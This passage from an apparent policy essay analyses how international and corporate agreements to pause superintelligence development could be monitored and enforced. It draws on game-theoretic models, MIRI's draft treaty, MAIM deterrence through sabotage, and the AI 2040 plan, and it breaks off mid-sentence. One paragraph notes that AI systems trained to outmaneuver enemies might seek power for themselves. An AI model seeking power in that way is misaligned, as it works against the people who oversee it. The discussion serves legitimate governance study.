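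Game theorists call this problem renegotiation. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin (1989) asked which agreements survive when the parties can always drop a punishment they both dislike. An agreement that relies on the threat of a long mutual race does not survive, because both parties would gain by ending the race early, but a punishment can hold up if the victim of the violation gains from it.

In an AI agreement, the violator could hold back while the victim advances alone, after which both would return to restraint. With the payoffs above and d = 0.9, one month of this is enough to deter cheating. The violator gains 0.20 by cheating but then loses 0.59, after discounting, by getting S (−0.15) instead of C (0.50) for a month. It still does better by accepting the penalty than by racing for another month first, as long as the victim insists on the penalty either way. The victim has no reason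 to forgive early, because it gets T instead of C while the violator holds back.

In practice, nobody may know how long the victim needs to catch up, and the violator cannot forget what it learned. Letting one party advance alone also exposes everyone to some danger. A party that earns 0.70 instead of 0.50 whenever its rival is found guilty also has a reason to make accusations, so this kind of penalty needs a neutral body to decide whether a violation took place.

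### Why a long future makes terms harder to settle

The repeated game suggests that patient parties should find it easy to cooperate. Fearon showed that patience also has a drawback, because states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it.

In his model, two states can sign either of two agreements, both better than none, but each state prefers a different one. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way, and both are worse off without an agreement while they wait. Once one gives way, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma like the one above. If they care a great deal about the future, threats of retaliation can sustain either agreement. But caring about the future also makes better terms worth more, because they last, and makes the losses from waiting seem smaller, so both states hold out longer.

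In the equilibrium with the longest delays in one of Fearon's examples, states that discount the future by 10 percent a year settle within a year about 63 percent of the time. The same formula gives 39 percent if they discount it by 5 percent.

An agreement's terms also affect its enforcement. Suppose that cooperation is worth 1 a year to two states together, that an unanswered violation is worth 1.5 a year to either, and that mutual conflict costs each of them 0.5 a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, an agreement that splits the benefits equally can survive a detection delay of up to 6.9 years. If one state gets 80 percent, the limit falls to 4.3 years, because the other state has more reason to cheat. These delays are as unrealistic for AI as the earlier one, but the comparison shows that a state that wins better terms by holding out may need more monitoring to protect them.

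A temporary agreement should be easier to reach. Fearon finds that states spend less time holding out for better terms when the gains from cooperation will soon disappear. The two AI companies might agree more readily to a six-month pause than to a permanent one, but they would also lose less future cooperation if they cheated.

The result is clearest when there are only two possible agreements. If negotiators can offer any compromise, they agree immediately in some models, while in others patient parties still wait longer. Fearon also cites studies of negotiations over trade, finance and arms in which governments worried more about who would give way than about cheating. But governments have no reason to bargain hard over an agreement they do not expect to enforce. They may sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. The US–China AI dialogue would fit this explanation, though it would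 look much the same if the two governments had not got further yet.

### Responses other than a race

A race is only one possible response, and often a poor one. The following is a rough comparison.

| Response | Speed | Cost to the responder | Why a violator may not believe the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed development | Quick to start, slow to catch up | The benefits of the pause, and a more dangerous race | The victim may fear a race more than losing |
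| Withdrawal of benefits | Quick if the responder controls them | Lost trade or joint research | Another supplier may step in |
| Sanctions | Often slow to hurt | Lost trade and strained alliances | Other countries may refuse to join or lose interest |
| Sabotage | Quick if the attacker has prepared access | Retaliation and exposure of its methods | It may fail against a well-protected site |
| Force | Quick to carry out | War, perhaps nuclear war | The responder may not dare |

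A private company can lawfully resume development or withdraw benefits, but it cannot bomb a competitor. Penalties under national law depend on governments.

Sanctions have a mixed record. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci thought sanctions were instrumental in changing North Korean leaders' minds when the country first tried to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1990s. But sanctions usually need a coalition, and countries that a violation does not threaten may see little reason to join. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's.

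Potential partners also have to believe the evidence. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to win support for the charge, and many friendly governments concluded that they could not trust American evidence. Some countries may also have found it convenient to dispute the evidence, since accepting it would have obliged them to act.

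An AI coalition might hold together better, since an out-of-control superintelligence could threaten every country. But before giving up valuable trade, a government would have to believe in that danger and accept technical evidence that few people can assess. A disputed estimate of how many chips a training run used could divide a coalition even more easily than a disputed chemical sample.

### The steps in MIRI's draft agreement

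The most detailed plan for responding to violations of an AI agreement comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also restrict research that might lead to superintelligence. The response to a suspected violation has several steps:

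1. A government that suspects a violation notifies the other party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI based this step, allows ten days.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the government can ask an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, to arrange an inspection. If the Council agrees, the host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.
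3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action.
4. A member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence can restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, it can sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy the facilities by military force.

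In an emergency, a member may attack without first imposing sanctions. As soon as security permits, it must state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. The Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. The other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions.

The smaller steps make the threats more believable. Nobody would expect an airstrike over a late report, so a treaty with no other penalty would invite a series of small violations. The surrender of hardware also has some of the advantages of Farrell and Maskin's solution. It weakens the violator without forcing the other parties to race, so they would have less reason to waive the penalty.

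However, the middle steps may fail in the case that matters most, a dispute between the United States and China. An inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, which seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. The accuser would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide alone whether to go further. The promise not to retaliate is even weaker, because a nuclear power whose data centers had just been bombed would be unlikely to accept that the attack was proportionate, especially if it denied the violation.

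Similar treaties often leave all this unsaid, but Scher and colleagues spell it out because, they argue, deterrence works better when everyone knows the rules. They also hope that explicit conditions will make the right to use force harder to abuse. Their precedents come from nuclear proliferation and are not very encouraging. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but both countries still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite UN sanctions.

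The draft tries to prevent a similar withdrawal. A country that withdraws has to give twelve months' notice, remove or disable its large chip clusters under supervision, and accept that it could still face an attack if it later worked on superintelligence. MIRI mentions a faster alternative, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's chips. A threat to use a switch is more credible than a threat to start a war. But a government could also use its switch to gain an advantage, and a hacker might find a way to trigger it.

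The time available to respond to a violation depends on what the violator already has. MIRI would leave existing AI chips in use under supervision, and acknowledges that a country might then break out before others could stop it. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give sanctions time to work. MIRI accepts the shorter response time because it wants to preserve the benefits of current AI and is optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough. Whether that is the right choice depends heavily on how much time other countries would have to respond if the chips remained, which nobody has established.

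The draft has no end date, and the pause could last for decades, which also raises the problem Fearon identified. Each government has a lot to lose by cheating, but also a good reason to bargain hard over how many chips it can keep and who controls the Council.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain one another by threatening to disable any project that tried to build superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, a state would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and use missiles only if these failed. Knowing this, no state would think it worthwhile to rush to build superintelligence.

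Under MAIM, a state responds to a breakout by trying to stop it before it becomes decisive. A state that races in response lets the breakout continue and tries to catch up, which may be impossible. The MAIM threat could therefore deter a violator even when x in the earlier table is above 61 percent, if others notice the project in time and can disable it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that deterrence based on threats to attack data centers would work for long. Attacks would not stop researchers from improving algorithms or manufacturers from improving chips. As both improved, a dangerous project would need fewer chips and could spread them over more sites, until there was no large data center left to attack. Deterrence might therefore delay superintelligence but is unlikely to prevent it permanently.

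They also worry that AI projects will become much harder to sabotage, perhaps because AI systems will find and fix security flaws. Few cyberattacks have had much effect, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. A state that could no longer rely on sabotage would have only missiles left.

Better security can give a project more time before a rival state responds, but it can also make that state turn to missiles sooner. Suppose the state would lose 10 if the project succeeded. Sabotage carries an expected loss of 0.2 and stops the project 30 percent of the time, while a missile strike carries a loss of 2 and stops it 80 percent of the time. The state gains from sabotage once it thinks the project is more than 7 percent likely to succeed, and it prefers missiles only above 36 percent. If better security makes sabotage useless, the state does nothing until the probability reaches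 25 percent and then fires missiles.

A state might also attack by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training a very advanced model in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. Deterrence also fails if a state does not know that its project would provoke an attack. During the Cold War, governments had to agree broadly on what nuclear weapons could do. Governments today would need a similar understanding of AI, whose capabilities keep changing.

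Finally, a state that expects sabotage and conflict may train its AI systems to outmaneuver an enemy. Such training could encourage the systems to seek power for themselves. But states might train them this way even without MAIM, and any delay from sabotage would give researchers longer to make the systems safe, so the overall effect is unclear.

Other critics have raised similar doubts about the proposal's stability, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr in 2025. In April 2025, David Abecassis of MIRI asked what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. By November he had helped write MIRI's draft agreement, which keeps the threat of sabotage and force but adds inspections and a written limit on training.

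Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang already answer part of the criticism by treating missiles as a last resort. They also argue that threatening sabotage would burden states less and be less likely to fail than other ways of protecting themselves, such as racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this comparison matters, since a race could also lead to nuclear war. They do not know whether racing or threatening sabotage would be more dangerous. A carefully limited form of deterrence might reduce the risk, but they see no reliable way to work out how much pressure is enough.

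### Combining threats with an agreement

MAIM could in principle work without an agreement, since a state does not need its rival's permission to threaten it. But the rival has to know what would provoke an attack and believe it will be safe if it stops short of that. Without an agreement, two governments could disagree about where the limit lies. A state might also suspect that its rival would sabotage any large AI project, dangerous or not, and so see no safety in holding back.

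An agreement could reduce these problems. With a limit like MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, both sides would know what counts as dangerous, although they would have to revise the limit as algorithms improved. Inspectors could visit a suspicious data center before anyone attacked it, and interviews could uncover research that a missile strike couldn't stop. The agreement in turn needs a response to a breakout that would otherwise succeed before the other side caught up. MAIM therefore seems more useful as the last step in enforcing an agreement than as a replacement for one.

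Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a broader case for combining the two. They think enforceable rules could reverse the usual commercial pressure by making violations cost more than the precautions they avoid, which would give careful developers an advantage over reckless ones. States could also cooperate on safety research and on preventing misuse, even if they could not agree to limit capabilities.

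Deterrence and cooperation would each make the other more valuable, because deterrence would give safety researchers more time and cooperation would let them do more with it. Suppose researchers have three years before superintelligence arrives and make one unit of progress a year on safety. Cooperation doubles their rate, and deterrence gives them two more years. They make six units of progress with cooperation alone, five with deterrence alone and ten with both.

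With these numbers, the combination would backfire if threats made the two governments so hostile that joint research nearly stopped and the rate fell below 1.2 units a year. Five years would then produce less progress than three years of undisturbed cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore recommend cooperation with confidence but remain undecided about deterrence. They would take deterrence more seriously if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. By then, however, governments might have little time to agree on what they would and would not attack.

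## Stability as capabilities and membership change

Threats and inspections that keep parties to an agreement today may fail in two years if one party grows stronger or a new competitor emerges. If one party expects that another will soon be able to break the agreement without serious consequences, it may refuse to sign now, even though the agreement would currently benefit both.

### The commitment problem

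Fighting destroys part of what two sides are fighting over, so both would usually prefer some peaceful division. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) explains how a **commitment problem** can stop them from agreeing on one even when neither has private information. A side that is about to become stronger would have to promise not to use its new strength, and nobody can hold it to that promise.

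In one of the models Powell discusses, a declining state and a rising state divide a territory that is worth 1 in every period. Either can start a war, and the winner keeps the whole territory permanently. Suppose the rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning now and a 70 percent chance from the next period on. Suppose also that a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a period. If it waits, the best the rising state can offer is the whole territory for one period. After that, the rising state could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a period by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and at most 0.4 is left for the declining state. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting is worth an average of at most

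0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43

The declining state therefore attacks, even though both states would have done better with a permanent split of 55 to 45 in its favor, which the rising state would break as soon as it could get 0.6 by fighting. If the rising state's chance of winning grew by only 10 percentage points a period, waiting could be worth up to 0.62 to the declining state, which would no longer have this reason to attack. In general, Powell finds that agreement is bound to fail when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

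Civil wars can start in the same way. Rebels who expect a briefly weak government to withdraw any concession once it recovers may attack while it is still weak. This problem doesn't arise in infinitely repeated games because the players' strength never changes.

Powell doubted that economic growth changes military power fast enough to cause war. AI might change military power faster, though nobody knows by how much.

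Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Similarly, if the leader in AI development gives a rival chips or research in return for a pause, the rival can use them to demand more later.

Better information doesn't solve a commitment problem, and it can make conflict start sooner. In 1939, Britain became more confident about what Hitler wanted and concluded that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. An AI agreement could likewise end if an inspector accurately reports that a rival will soon be able to break out of it safely.

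Powell also describes a reason for war that doesn't require a shift in power. If a state spends 1 unit a year to deter an attack and discounts the future by 5 percent a year, deterrence has a total cost of about 20 units in today's terms. The state would prefer a war that removed the threat at an expected cost of 15. A government could make the same calculation about a pause that needed expensive inspections forever.

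### A pause that becomes harder to protect

An agreement can become unstable even if neither side visibly gains on the other. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

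During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, and their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower starts a secret program later in the pause, it has more computing power to close the same gap. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months if it starts at the beginning of the pause to 8.61 months if it starts after one year and 5.74 months if it starts after two. The leader must discover the program and restart its own work within this response window to avoid being overtaken.

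Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth another 4, which two racing countries would share equally. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. The payoffs are then:

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
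- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. R is higher than S, so a country that discovers a breakout in time would rather race than keep waiting, which makes its threat to restart credible.

#### Two limits on monitoring

Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret program, in discoveries per month. If the response window is w months, they miss the program for the whole window with probability exp(−mw). A country that cheats gets T if they miss it and R if they don't, so cheating does not pay if

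1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0) × exp(−mw) ≤ 2.5

which means that m has to be at least 0.383/w. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the agreement needs.

Each country also has to be willing to pay for the monitoring, which costs it 27m. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race (C − R), so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. When the window is 6.89 months, this is also the lowest m that deters a breakout. If the window is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost each country more than it gains by pausing instead of racing.

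| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for it | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The catch-up time passes 6.89 months in month 18.9, after which the countries can no longer sustain the pause. The gap between their best models has not changed by then, so a government that watched only the gap would get no warning.

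#### How much protection deterrence gives

When monitoring is just sufficient to deter a breakout, an attempt would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The follower complies because the 32 percent chance of ending up in a race is just enough to offset the potential gain. If it privately valued an unanswered breakout at 4.0 instead of 3.2, it could expect about 3.05 from cheating and 2.5 from complying.

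More monitoring would make a breakout less likely to succeed, but enough of it would cost the countries more than they gain from the pause. If they spent their entire gain on inspections, a breakout at the start would still succeed 51 percent of the time. Reducing this to 10 percent would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain.

Racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries accept the inspections. If each expects the other to advance, it advances too, because advancing gives it 1.0 rather than 0.6. The countries therefore still need to trust each other somewhat, even when monitoring removes the incentive to cheat.

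#### What would make the pause last longer

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
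| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |

The pause in the example is scheduled to last three years. When monitoring costs half as much, this schedule sets the limit of 31.8 months, because after that point a secret program could not overtake the leader before the leader restarts.

An agreement can also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. With a three-year pause in Gan's simulation, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 2.3 percent to 1.6 percent, or by about a third. The game assumes a higher risk of 10 percent. As an illustration, Gan applies the same proportional cut, which lowers that risk to 6.8 percent and raises C to 2.6. The countries then have less reason to cheat and will accept a higher monitoring cost. The extra time would remain even if checking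 the safety research raised that cost by a quarter.

A pause is more difficult for similar countries. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two countries could start a pause only if monitoring became much cheaper. If they are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead, so a pause between them can hold only if a small lead is not decisive.

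Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, but an agreement could limit it. In the model, the response window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a freeze on the number of chips would stop it from shrinking.

#### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The dates are very sensitive to the risk of catastrophe. The game uses a risk of 40 percent, but in Gan's simulation of AI development, a race from the start ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At 80 percent, the leader would rather wait than restart, so monitoring cannot deter a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat of restarting credible, and the pause can then hold until month 10.4. At a risk of 28 percent, the countries would gain so little from the pause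 that they would give it up almost immediately.

The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after restarting on schedule. If only finishing first mattered, the breakout would fail. The exact month is therefore unreliable, but the direction of the effect seems more reliable, because a secret program with more computers should take less time to close the same gap.

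### Why a leader might need a rival that can still race

The stronger party can also break an agreement. Suppose Ruth pays Karim every month to keep his bakery closed. After two years, his customers have all switched to her shop, and he could no longer compete if he reopened. Ruth then has no reason to keep paying him. If Karim foresees this, he will reopen while he still has customers, and if Ruth foresees that, she will not start paying him.

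Suppose instead that she teaches him some of her older recipes each month. If she ever stops, he can still open a decent bakery, so she has a reason to continue.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a similar arrangement between two states. Each can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. A state that accumulates enough discoveries develops transformative AI, which benefits it permanently and harms the other. Under the arrangement, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on.

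If the leader shares technology in return for the laggard not racing, the leader is sure to finish first, and the laggard gets useful technology that the leader has already tested. Cash payments can fail because the gap keeps growing while the leader pays. The laggard would resume racing just before its threat to race became worthless, so the leader would stop paying shortly before that. Expecting this, the laggard would resume racing earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats back to the start of the agreement. Technology sharing avoids this commitment problem by keeping the balance of power steady.

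The pact holds only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states keep the pact when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard prefers to race. If it is three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share anything.

Higher stakes can make the pact easier to sustain, because a leader with more to lose will share its technology even when the laggard is further behind. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in this example, the leader refuses to share, whatever the gap between them.

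Neither side needs perfect monitoring. In one version, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research in secret. The laggard may still comply if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be seriously harmful, since it would have to pay for research that it could otherwise get for free. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares technology on a fixed schedule. This also works in some cases, although the laggard cannot tell a leader that has broken the pact from one that has nothing to share because of bad luck.

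Stafford and Trager's results seem to conflict with Gan's, in which the leader is safer when the follower is weaker, but the two concern different agreements. In Gan's, the leader also stops developing AI, so the main danger is that the follower catches up before anyone notices. Under a technology-sharing pact, the leader continues development, and the follower needs some way to punish it for not sharing. The pact therefore prevents a dangerous race but not transformative AI, so a government that wanted nobody to build it would need a different agreement.

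### How large a lead the first defector gets

The design of an agreement affects how far ahead a party can get by being the first to break it. Aarne and Petrie describe this with a simple condition. Suppose cooperation is worth 1, winning a race is worth V, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and otherwise the first defector wins it with probability f, nobody gains by defecting as long as

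V × (1 − p) × f < 1

If V is 1.5 and p is 10 percent, f has to be below 0.74. If V is 2, f has to be below 0.56, which is only slightly above an even chance. Aarne and Petrie chose the lower value of V because they think states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. A government that badly wanted to dominate the others would need much stronger deterrence.

Secure hardware on AI chips could support two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, the hardware proves what each chip has done but does not stop anyone from breaking the rules. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the hardware blocks forbidden work, and most or all of the parties must approve any change to the rules.

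Chips that enforce rules automatically may give the first defector a larger lead than chips that only report violations. With automatic enforcement, a state that secretly finds a way around the rules can use all its chips freely while its rivals' chips remain restricted. The rivals then have to work out how to remove the restrictions from their own hardware. If the chips only report violations, the rivals can resume work as soon as they see one, which keeps f close to one half.

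A verification-based agreement has a different weakness, because each side keeps a large stock of chips that it could immediately turn to forbidden work. One violation could therefore set off a sudden and very dangerous race. This would increase p, which should make everyone more reluctant to cheat, but the consequences would be terrible if someone did. Automatic rules would also be better if a party could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie do not find that plausible at present.

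The condition also applies to the decision to join. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning a race would join an equal agreement with V at 1.5 only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17 percent. The laggard could offer better terms to persuade the leader to join, but if the laggard later catches up, it may want to withdraw them, which can cause a dispute.

### When more parties have to join

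A larger membership creates another difficulty, because each party may want the agreement to exist but prefer that the others bear its burdens. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett, who argued in 2003 that environmental treaties work when their terms make both participation and compliance self-enforcing. Barrett studied how many countries can join such a treaty before one would do better by leaving.

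Suppose there are ten parties. A party that shows restraint gives up 1, and its restraint gives every party, including itself, 0.3. No party would show restraint alone, because it would lose 0.7 overall. If all ten did, each would gain 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2. Coalition members decide together whether to show restraint, and they show it only if it benefits them. Outsiders give up nothing but still gain 0.3 from each member's restraint.

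| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Does anyone want to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, because restraint would bring −0.1 | 0 | There is no restraint to leave |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0, because the other three give up | No |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | Yes |

Only a coalition of four is stable. If one member left, restraint would no longer be worthwhile for the other three, so each member knows that the agreement depends on its staying. No outsider wants to become the fifth member, because it gets 1.2 outside and would get only 0.5 inside. The ten parties get a total of 8 with this coalition, compared with 20 if everyone joined.

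If the tenth member left, the other nine would still get 1.7 each by continuing their restraint and nothing by giving it up, so they could not credibly threaten to give it up in response. The same temptation to forgive weakens a threat between two parties, and it grows with the number of members because each departure matters less to those who remain.

The result depends on how the parties' restraint combines. Pollution is roughly additive, but one company or country might be able to build a dangerous AI while everyone else holds back. Suppose restraint is worth 3 to each party if all ten hold back, and nothing otherwise. Full membership still gives each party a net 2, and nobody would leave because one departure would reduce all ten to 0. However, each party could refuse to join until the others paid it, since the other nine would gain up to 18 in total from its agreement. The example leaves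 out any special reward for a party that abandons restraint alone, which is the main worry in an AI race.

#### Trade measures

In the first example, a member that leaves the full agreement of ten gains 0.7, so any penalty larger than 0.7 would keep it in. Suppose the members restrict trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.1 for each member. A party that left the other nine would lose 0.9, so it would stay.

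But four members can impose a loss of only 0.4 on a fifth party, too little to persuade it to join. The restrictions attract new members only once about eight parties have joined. The agreement could therefore stay at four members even though full membership would also be stable. One solution is a rule that the agreement takes effect only after eight parties have signed. The Montreal Protocol combined a minimum number of ratifications with restrictions on trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members.

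As with other sanctions, the members would also lose trade by imposing these restrictions, which the example ignores.

#### Side payments

The four original members could pay others to join. If the four were certain to stay, they could give each of the other six 0.7. All ten would then show restraint, and each original member would get 0.95 instead of 0.2.

However, the founders would then have the same reason to leave as any other member. With ten members, the agreement no longer depends on any one of them, and a founder that left would get 2.7 and avoid paying its share of the side payments. Side payments can therefore enlarge a coalition only if something else holds the founders to their promise.

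The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries technology rather than cash for joining. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but many countries without such weapons objected that they would get nothing in return. According to Stafford and Trager, the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968 only after negotiators had added guarantees about access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons today, and nine have them.

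It is hard to know how much of this success came from the bargain, because some countries were also protected by a nuclear-armed ally. There is some evidence that civilian nuclear assistance made recipients more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although most major suppliers began to demand safeguards after India's 1974 nuclear test. Technology shared to reward restraint in AI could have the same drawback.

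#### Chip supply

Withholding AI chips could be more effective than most trade measures because it both penalizes an outsider and slows any attempt it makes to race. An outsider that could not buy or make enough chips to race would gain very little by refusing to join. Aarne and Petrie note that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggest that governments could deliberately keep it that way. Even a superpower that left the agreement would then need time to rebuild production, during which the remaining members could respond.

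Countries that make essential chip parts have a great deal of power over the agreement. They have to be members, so they could demand large concessions for joining. A country cut off from chips also has a strong reason to develop its own, so the restriction may weaken over time. The coalition led by the United States and China that Scher and colleagues propose would include the two largest AI powers from the start, but it would still depend on chip producers elsewhere.

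### Plan A as a test

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040*, a plan that faces nearly all of these difficulties. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Gan summarizes it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

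According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, the two countries would track 98.5 percent of AI chips through audited data centers and open their research to each other. Each side's newest data centers would be where the other could reach them, so a country that broke the agreement could lose much of the computing power it hoped to use.

The five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. But under Plan A, a secret program could use only untracked chips. Gan does not calculate this case, but the formula for equal countries can give a rough estimate. Suppose a country hides a program with 1.5 percent of the computing power of a full-speed effort, and a breakout becomes decisive once the program has made as much progress as a full-speed effort would in 12 months.

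| Start of the secret program | Time to a decisive breakout |
|---|---|
| Beginning of the pause | 38 months |
| After 3 years | 12 months |
| After 5 years | 4 months |

The breakout time falls so far because total computing power doubles every six months and the program keeps its 1.5 percent share. After five years, that share is about 15 times the computing power of a full-speed effort at the start of the pause. The breakout time would fall below Gan's limit of 6.89 months in month 49, almost a year before the planned end of the pause. If computing power doubled only once a year, a breakout would still take about 16 months after five years. On these assumptions, limiting the production of new chips may matter as much as tracking nearly all of them.

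The plan also has a deadline, since its designers assume, according to the news summary, that nobody will be able to build up computing power that inspectors cannot track for about ten years. They expect the verification technology to need only one or two years of development. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this is far too optimistic. He points out that the project's own assessment describes core work on inspections and reporting as not started or not on track, while the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

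The plan may also bring rivals closer together in capability. It calls for "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely" toward superintelligence, as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), and Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, describes it as letting many of them catch up to near the frontier. A country that shares in the benefits has less reason to break the agreement, and no single company or government gets a monopoly. But in Gan's model, near-equal rivals have less time to respond to a breakout. Each new developer near the frontier is also another party that must be willing to stay in the agreement.

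Someone therefore has to be able to tighten the limits as computing power grows, decide what newcomers may do and settle disputes about missing chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions and so contains only half a deal. This seems a serious gap in an agreement meant to last more than a decade. If two governments could not agree on new limits in 2036, the 2035 limits would remain in force and protect them less each month.

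Friedman also criticizes the plan for treating Taiwan and other third parties as minor complications. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and both the United States and China have strong interests in its future. If China gained control of Taiwan's chip factories, or the United States moved enough of their production home, one side could build chips without the other's consent. That side would then have a much better opportunity to break a deal that had suited both.

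## Agreements among AI companies and the role of government

An agreement between AI companies could have an outside enforcer, unlike one between the United States and China, because every company answers to at least one government that can fine it, sue it or order it to stop. However, competition law restricts what rival companies may promise each other and how they may respond when one of them cheats.

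### The text of the White House Accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

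The text fits on one page. It calls on companies that train and deploy the most capable models to set up four layers of control:

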